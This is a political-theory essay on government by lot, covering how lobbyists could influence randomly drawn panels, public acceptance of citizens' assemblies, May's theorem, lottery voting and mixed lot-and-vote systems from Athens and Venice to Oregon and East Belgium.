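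Achen and Bartels's evidence concerns how voters treat politicians. It may weaken the case for elections, but it does not show what people would do in office if they never faced voters. As Landa and Pevnick acknowledge, no country governed by lot exists to study, so both sides rely on theory.

### Where influence would move

Choosing by lot does prevent one kind of corruption. A company can help candidates who share its views win an election, but before a draw it does not know whom to support. To expect a majority on a panel of 100 drawn from a million people, it would have to win the support of more than half a million of them, though after the draw it needs only 51 panel members.

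The political theorist Peter Stone calls the protection before the draw a "sanitizing effect", because a lottery excludes every reason for preferring one person to another, including the bad ones. *The lottery as a democratic institution* (Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, 2013) lists the prevention of corruption among eight benefits that supporters expect from random selection. Stone's argument is a good answer to worries about who gets into office, but it does not address what happens to people once they are there. A lottery also excludes good reasons for rejecting someone, such as a record of fraud.

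Wealthy groups could also try to influence the whole population. Landa and Pevnick expect energy companies to keep trying to shape public opinion on climate change, because the public's views would still determine the views of those drawn. Guerrero considers this harder than influencing an election, because an advertisement can make a candidate seem likeable or dishonest but can't give a future panel member detailed instructions on how to write a law. Landa and Pevnick answer that such instructions aren't necessary, since well-funded movements could recruit people to a broad ideology and then lobby and reward any supporters who were drawn.

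The length of members' terms creates a dilemma. If members serve briefly, lobbyists have little time to build relationships with them, but the members depend on civil servants for information, and officials who dislike a new policy can delay it until the next group arrives. If members serve for many years, they can learn to challenge officials, but lobbyists have time to get to know them. Landa and Pevnick conclude that changing the term length mostly exchanges one danger for the other.

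Guerrero tries to protect his legislatures by dividing their work into stages. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups first make proposals, and the more experienced members choose which to examine. The members then hear from experts, interested parties and people the policy would affect before they deliberate and vote. An assembly of experienced members oversees the choice of speakers, and the experts might be chosen at random.

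Kolodny finds several points at which organised interests could influence the process. Few people would know that a legislature for water policy existed, so the industries it regulated would probably submit most of the proposals. They could also submit so many that proposals for stricter rules got lost among them. Later, the members would consult a poll of citizens who had followed five days of discussion on the final proposals. Most people could not take a week off work, but an industry could pay its supporters to attend. A citizen who cared about all twenty policy areas would want an organisation to follow them on their behalf, and that organisation would look much like a political party.

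Those who run the meetings have influence too. In the French conventions, Pénigaud de Mourgues saw facilitators act as the true "masterminds" of the deliberations, with few checks on their conduct. The members valued their help, readily accepted the organisers' plans and seemed largely unaware of how much the organisation shaped their work. A few persuasive members also drew attention to their own causes at the expense of others. None of this requires bribery or bad faith. But the facilitators were neither elected nor chosen by lot, so if they shape the result, neither method explains their authority.

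Organisers could publish the instructions they give to facilitators and let a second panel review how the first was run. Guerrero's oversight assembly has a similar purpose. Such a review would make hidden influence easier to detect, although the second panel would need its own facilitators.

Samuel Bagg, who would limit randomly chosen citizens to oversight, accepts more of the critics' case than Guerrero does. In the debate published by Hennig and colleagues, he suggests that powerful groups might find panel members easier to influence than politicians, because the members have no ties to broader social groups that could support or restrain them. Oversight carries less risk because lobbyists have less to gain from influencing a panel that only decides whether officials broke a rule than one that writes the tax code, and because members of an oversight panel need less help from experts.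 Bagg's reply to Landa and Pevnick is the most convincing, but he gives up the idea of replacing elections.

### Whether people accept a panel's decisions

Some defenders of panels hope that the public will trust ordinary citizens more than politicians. Survey research supports this only in part. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in 15 Western European countries. Support was highest among those who had less education, felt less competent in politics or were hostile to political elites. These are largely the people panels are supposed to win back. But support also depended on whether people expected the assembly to reach a decision they liked.

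Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, described different ways of making a decision to 3,102 people in Belgium and measured their support for the political system in an experiment. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, consulting a panel tended to raise support when the government adopted all its recommendations, and lowered support when the government adopted none. This gives governments a reason to follow a panel's advice even when they think it is wrong, so an advisory panel may gain real power without the safeguards that designers would want for a binding one.

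Referendums offer a different kind of evidence, because the votes have real consequences. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters in British Columbia supported the voting system the citizens' assembly had recommended, just short of the 60 per cent the government required. Support fell to 39 per cent in a second vote in 2009. In 2018, 66 per cent of Irish voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban on abortion after an assembly had recommended a change. None of these results shows how many voters deferred to the assembly and how many simply agreed with it.

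The surveys and referendums are also about panels whose proposals someone else could reject. People might react differently to a binding decision that raised their taxes or closed their local hospital. Lafont's concern about compliance would matter most in such cases, and Pénigaud de Mourgues argues that nobody yet knows how the public would respond.

Members of a citizens' assembly can also distrust the public. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, by the end of the French climate convention its members distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. Politicians may distrust the public too, but they still need its votes.

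## Political equality, and systems that combine lots with votes

Critics and defenders of government by lot both appeal to political equality, but they want different things to be equal. A majority vote gives every ballot the same weight. A random ballot gives every voter the same chance of deciding the outcome alone, and sortition gives every citizen the same chance of a seat on the panel that decides. A system can achieve one of these kinds of equality and fall far short of the others.

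### Majority rule on two options

The best-known mathematical argument for majority rule concerns a choice between two alternatives, x and y. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, supposed that each voter prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent, and that the group's result is x, y or a tie. He set four conditions:

- Decisiveness: every profile leads to exactly one of these results.
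- Anonymity: the result stays the same when voters swap ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter's preference reverses, so does the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is x or a tie, and one voter then moves towards x while nobody else changes, the result is x.

Simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the number of voters on each side matters. If the two numbers are equal, reversing every ballot leaves them equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse as well, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. Suppose five voters divide 3 to 2 in favour of x. If one of the three were indifferent, the vote would be tied 2 to 2. When that voter moves to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner. Repeating this step covers every larger majority.

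Groups that want to protect the status quo reject neutrality. British Columbia did so when it required 60 per cent support for a new voting system. Saunders notes that May himself accepted such exceptions for constitutional rights.

Saunders also points out that May considered only rules without chance, and gave no reason for this. Most of May's conditions, restated in terms of probability, hold for the random ballot. It assigns exactly one lottery to each profile, the lottery stays the same when voters swap ballots, and the chances of x and y trade places when everyone's preference reverses. Responsiveness holds only in a weaker form. With five voters, the third vote for x raises its chance from 2/5 to 3/5, whereas under majority rule that vote makes x the winner.

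These weaker conditions no longer single out one rule, since drawing the winner with probability proportional to squared votes also meets them. The random ballot is special because each extra vote for x adds the same amount to x's chance of winning, however other people vote. If there are n voters and a unanimous choice is certain to win, n equal steps must raise that chance from 0 to 1, so each vote adds 1/n. Under majority rule, a vote adds nothing unless it makes or breaks a tie.

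May's theorem applies only to choices between two alternatives. In the running example, majority voting meets his conditions on each pair but still produces a cycle.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Equal influence can also mean an equal chance of changing the result. Majority rule and random ballot both give every voter the same chance, but that chance can be much larger under majority rule. With five voters and two options, a voter decides a majority vote when the other four split evenly. If those four vote by tossing fair coins, this happens in 6 of 16 equally likely cases, a chance of 3/8. Under a random ballot the chance is 1/5.

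The gap widens in larger groups. With about a million voters, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome is one in a million under a random ballot. Under majority rule, it is about one in 1,250, according to a formula in *Freedom and Voting Power* (Sher, 2018).

The figure for majority rule is higher because many voters can be decisive at once. A random ballot has exactly one deciding voter in each draw, so the voters' chances of being decisive always sum to 1. When five people split 3 to 2 under majority rule, any of the three in the majority could have reversed the result by voting the other way. This split occurs in 20 of the 32 possible cases, so majority rule has 3 × 20/32 = 15/8 decisive voters on average. Among a million coin-tossing voters, there is usually no decisive voter, but about once in 630 elections the margin is a single vote and half a million people are decisive.

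Sher treats control over a decision as a scarce resource and concludes that the random ballot wastes some of it. This conclusion depends on the assumption that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side. Sher calls independence unrealistic and notes that FBI director James Comey's announcement days before the 2016 US presidential election may have moved many votes together. The table shows how much the assumption matters for a million voters.

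| How the other voters behave | Chance of deciding a majority vote | Chance under a random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Each independently chooses x with probability 51 per cent | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Support for x could equally well be anything from 45 to 55 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Support for x could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

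Majority rule gives voters more control in elections that are likely to be close, and almost none in elections where one side has a small but reliable lead. The random ballot gives each voter the same chance of deciding the result in both.

Even equal votes can leave some people with no influence. Saunders describes a group of nine in which five members always vote together. Under majority rule the other four can never change a result, but under a random ballot each would have a 1/9 chance of deciding it. Weighted votes can have the same effect. In 1958 the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A measure needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could make a difference only if the other countries' votes for a measure totaled exactly 11. That could never happen, because those countries all had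 even numbers of votes.

### Saunders on permanent minorities

Groups that always lose are central to Saunders's case for the random ballot, which he calls lottery voting. He imagines a society in which three quarters of the people are economisers, who always want the cheaper policy, and a quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for trees and clean streets. Under majority rule the economisers win every vote. If an official tossed a coin each time instead, the aesthetes could expect to win half the votes, which also seems unfair because they are only a quarter of the population. A random ballot gives them a 1/4 chance of winning each vote.

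Saunders argues that this treats people as equals, because the larger group has a better chance only because it contains more people. One could object that an economiser is still three times as likely as an aesthete to get their way. Saunders accepts this because he thinks a democracy should respect people's choices equally but need not satisfy them equally. The aesthetes can also improve their odds by persuading others. If a debate reduces the majority from 90 per cent to 60, the minority still loses under majority rule, but under a random ballot its chance of winning rises from 10 per cent to 40.

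The aesthetes might still be unlucky, since they would lose four votes in a row with probability (3/4)⁴, or 32 per cent. Taking turns would guarantee them one decision in four, but Saunders thinks each group would then try to get important decisions scheduled for its own turn. It is also unclear whose turn it would be when people change sides from one issue to the next.

A common objection to lottery voting is that it lets the few override the many, even when the few are racists or fanatics. Saunders replies that a policy that violates people's rights is wrong no matter how many people support it, so courts should be able to strike it down under either system. He would also allow a rule that an option with less than 10 per cent of the vote cannot win. He suspects that many votes for extremists are protest votes that people would not cast if their own ballot might decide the result.

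These replies only partly succeed. Courts can stop rights violations, but a town could ruin itself by building a huge stadium without violating anyone's rights. A 10 per cent threshold excludes the least popular ideas, but people whose favourite is likely to fall just short would do better to vote insincerely for their second choice. Saunders also recognises that groups have less reason to compromise when they have some chance of getting everything they want.

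He therefore recommends the method only where majority rule would exclude a persistent minority and none of the options is terrible. Where majorities shift from issue to issue, he thinks majority rule is probably better. This limited claim is easier to defend than a general case for random ballots, and it is enough to support his main point that political equality does not by itself require majority rule.

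Lottery voting can also produce inconsistent decisions. In an example adapted from Saunders, a government can afford only two of three measures: a tax cut, more money for schools and more money for defence. A third of the voters support each possible pair. Each measure therefore has two-thirds support, and all three would pass by majority vote. If an official draws a new ballot for each measure, all three pass with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. Drawing one ballot for all three questions avoids the problem, because every voter wants an affordable pair. The random ballot therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if the same ballot decides all connected questions.

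### Equal claims and equal shares

In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) defends lotteries by starting from the intuition that people with equally strong claims to a scarce good should draw lots for it. He argues that justice in such cases requires fair treatment as well as efficient and fair outcomes, and that fair treatment depends only on the intentions of whoever hands out the good. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. A doctor who gives it to the patient she likes better saves one life, just as a draw would, but her reason for choosing is unjust, and a lottery would have excluded it.

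Stone's *Sortition, Voting, and Democratic Equality* (2016) applies this idea to politics. When all citizens have equal claims to something, everyone should have it if there is enough, as with the right to vote, and they should draw lots if there is not. Elections make sense when an office is scarce and people's claims to it are unequal.

On this account, the case for sortition depends on whether citizens have equal claims to office. Delannoi, Stone and colleagues report that the Athenians thought they did. Most people in modern democracies believe that citizens have an equal right to choose officials and to compete for office, but not to hold it.

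According to a review of *The Luck of the Draw*, Stone's test for using a lot is whether the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good reasons it also keeps out. Choosing jurors by lot passes easily, but choosing surgeons by lot fails. A random ballot keeps out fewer good reasons than a lottery among policies would, because the lot picks only the voter whose ballot decides. As Saunders notes, somebody still chose the winning option deliberately.

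A fair draw gives everyone an equal chance of power, but it can still distribute power unequally. If a country drew one citizen by lot to rule as an absolute monarch for life, every citizen would have the same chance of being drawn, but the person chosen would hold all the power.

Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, replies that an equal share of power is worth very little in a large electorate. In Germany, 61.5 million people were entitled to elect 709 members of parliament, so each vote amounted to about 1/86,700 of a seat. Jakobi regards this influence as mainly symbolic and prefers an equal chance of real influence.

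If Germany drew the 709 members of its parliament by lot, each citizen would have about a 1 in 86,700 chance of getting a seat. On average, this would give each citizen as much power as an election does, but 709 people would hold all of it instead of every voter having a tiny share.

Elections also fill only 709 seats, and people have very unequal chances of winning one. Landa and Pevnick cite figures showing that nearly half the members of the US Congress had a net worth of over a million dollars and more than 80 per cent were men. They point out that the need to attract attention favours candidates with money or fame. A lottery can therefore make access to office more equal, but it takes away the equal say that elections give to people who never hold office. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* argues that a fully empowered legislature chosen entirely by lot conflicts with the ideal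 of rule by equal citizens who all take part.

This objection is weaker against a random ballot, because everyone votes, the voter whose ballot is drawn decides only one question, and everyone can take part again next time. It is much stronger against a panel that governs for years. One way to answer it is to give panels a limited task and leave other decisions to voters.

### Athens and Venice

Mixed systems use lots for some steps and votes for others. Arrow's problem arises at any step that reduces three or more options to one. The table compares a 2025 draft proposal from the blog Equality by Lot, *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, with five systems that people have used.

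| System | Drawn by lot | Put to a vote | Who decides last | Where Arrow's problem mainly arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | The council, the courts and most officials | Decrees, and elected posts such as general | The assembly, or a court if someone challenges a decree | The agenda and the assembly's vote |
| Venice | Some members of each group of electors | The next electors, then the doge | 41 electors | The final vote |
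| Ireland | 99 citizens | Recommendations, then an amendment | All voters | The panel's ballots and the drafting of the amendment |
| Oregon | About 20 voters | A statement, then a ballot measure | All voters | The agenda |
| East Belgium | A council and separate panels | Topics, recommendations and laws | An elected parliament | All three votes |
| Proposed juries | Juries of 500 to 1,000 | Agenda items and bills | A jury | The jury's vote |

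Each year the Athenians chose a council of 500 citizens by lot, 50 from each of ten tribes. The council prepared business for the assembly, where any adult male citizen could speak and vote. The Athenians elected their generals but chose most other officials by lot, many of whom served on boards of ten. Dimitri Courant notes in his chapter of Gastil and Wright that the draws were among volunteers, so only people who came forward had an equal chance. Anyone who thought a decree unlawful could challenge it before a court of several hundred jurors, also chosen by lot, which could annul it.

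Arrow's problem could arise whenever the assembly had several proposals before it, and the council's agenda could then affect which one won. Majority voting worked well in a court, which had only two options, to uphold the decree or annul it. But a court could not adopt a better decree. The council kept the power to set the agenda, but the Athenians made it hard for anyone to count on having that power. They drew a new council by lot every year and, as Delannoi and colleagues mention, drew one of its members each day to preside.

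In Venice, only nobles could sit on the Great Council, so equality did not extend beyond their class. The ten rounds for choosing a doge began with nine members drawn by lot. By the end of the fourth round there were 12 electors, who elected 25 people. Nine of the 25 were chosen by lot and elected 45 people. In the last draw, 11 of the 45 were chosen, and they elected the 41 people who chose the doge. Election to any of these groups required at least seven votes from nine electors, or nine votes from 11 or 12.

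This mixture of draws and large majorities made it hard for one faction to take over. Suppose a faction with 60 per cent of the Great Council faces one with 40 per cent. The larger would get at least seven of the first nine places about 23 per cent of the time, and the smaller about 2.5 per cent. In the other 74 per cent of cases, the two would have to agree on whom to elect. Delannoi and colleagues suggest that such procedures reduce conflict within an elite, because no faction has to fear that a rival will fill the deciding body with its supporters.

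Arrow's problem remained in the final vote, where the 41 electors could have several nominees before them.

### Panels that advise voters or parliaments

The Irish assembly, which received its topics from parliament, recommended replacing the constitutional article on abortion with a clause that let parliament legislate. A parliamentary committee then favoured simply deleting the article, but the government proposed a replacement. In the referendum of May 2018, voters could only accept or reject the government's text, and they accepted it.

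Everyone had an equal vote on these two options, and a majority vote between them meets May's conditions. The assembly, the committee and the government had already chosen among different ways of changing the constitution. Voters who preferred deletion to replacement had no way to say so. This probably made little difference to the result, since both versions opened the way to legal abortion, but on another issue the choice of wording could matter much more.

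Petitioners set the agenda for Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, since any group that collects enough signatures can put a new law to a statewide vote. For some of these measures, the organisers draw a panel of about 20 voters, balanced by traits such as age and party. The panel spends several days questioning supporters, opponents and experts, then writes a page of findings and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters.

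The panel has no power over the result, and in 2010 voters went against both panels. The first opposed a measure for longer prison sentences by 21 to 3, but it passed with 57 per cent of the vote. The second supported licensed medical marijuana shops by 13 to 11, but 56 per cent of voters rejected the measure. The review therefore keeps everyone's vote equal while giving a few people a larger role in informing the others. It doesn't address Arrow's problem, because the petitioners have already chosen which law to set against the status quo. If most voters would prefer a milder version to both, neither they nor the panel can choose it.

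In the German-speaking community of Belgium, a standing council of 24 people, who have served on earlier citizens' panels, chooses topics and follows up on recommendations. Its members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. For each topic, the organisers draw a separate panel of 25 to 50 residents by lot, which writes the recommendations. The elected parliament discusses these with the panel and must give reasons for rejecting any of them.

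Keeping the council and the panel separate prevents the people who choose a topic from also writing the recommendations. But it also means Arrow's problem can arise at more stages. The council may have a majority cycle over which topic to take up, the panel over which policy to recommend, and the parliament over which version to adopt. Because the parliament decides last, residents on neither the council nor the panel still influence the outcome by voting for members of parliament.

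### Juries that choose among bills

The 2025 proposal would give juries the final decision on most laws. Any elected legislator could propose an agenda item or a bill. Large juries, drawn for a short period, would choose which items to take up and then choose among the bills. The draft argues that politicians are better at writing proposals and ordinary people at judging them, just as diners can judge a meal they could not have cooked. It cites as a precedent the nomothetai, who approved Athenian laws in the fourth century BC. A commenter on the blog points out that the historian Mirko Canevaro disputes the reading of the evidence behind this claim.

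This design explicitly asks a jury to choose among more than two options, so Arrow's problem applies to the jury's vote. If the jurors were divided over three bills like the five voters in the running example, their majority preferences would form a cycle.

Legislators could also exploit the jury's voting rule. Suppose the jury uses plurality voting to choose between a and b, and 600 of its 1,000 jurors prefer a. A legislator who wants b could propose a near copy of a. If a's supporters divided evenly between the two versions, each version would get 300 votes and b would win with 400.

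Another commenter worried that legislators could stop popular ideas from reaching a jury. The author answers that a proposal needs only one legislator's support. A rival design by Alex Kovner and Keith Sutherland requires a sizeable group of legislators to back each bill. The author fears that this would give parties too much control but would accept a threshold of three or four legislators. A high threshold would simplify the jury's task, and with only two bills left, majority voting would meet May's conditions. But the legislators would have chosen those two bills, so Arrow's problem would move from the jury to the legislators.
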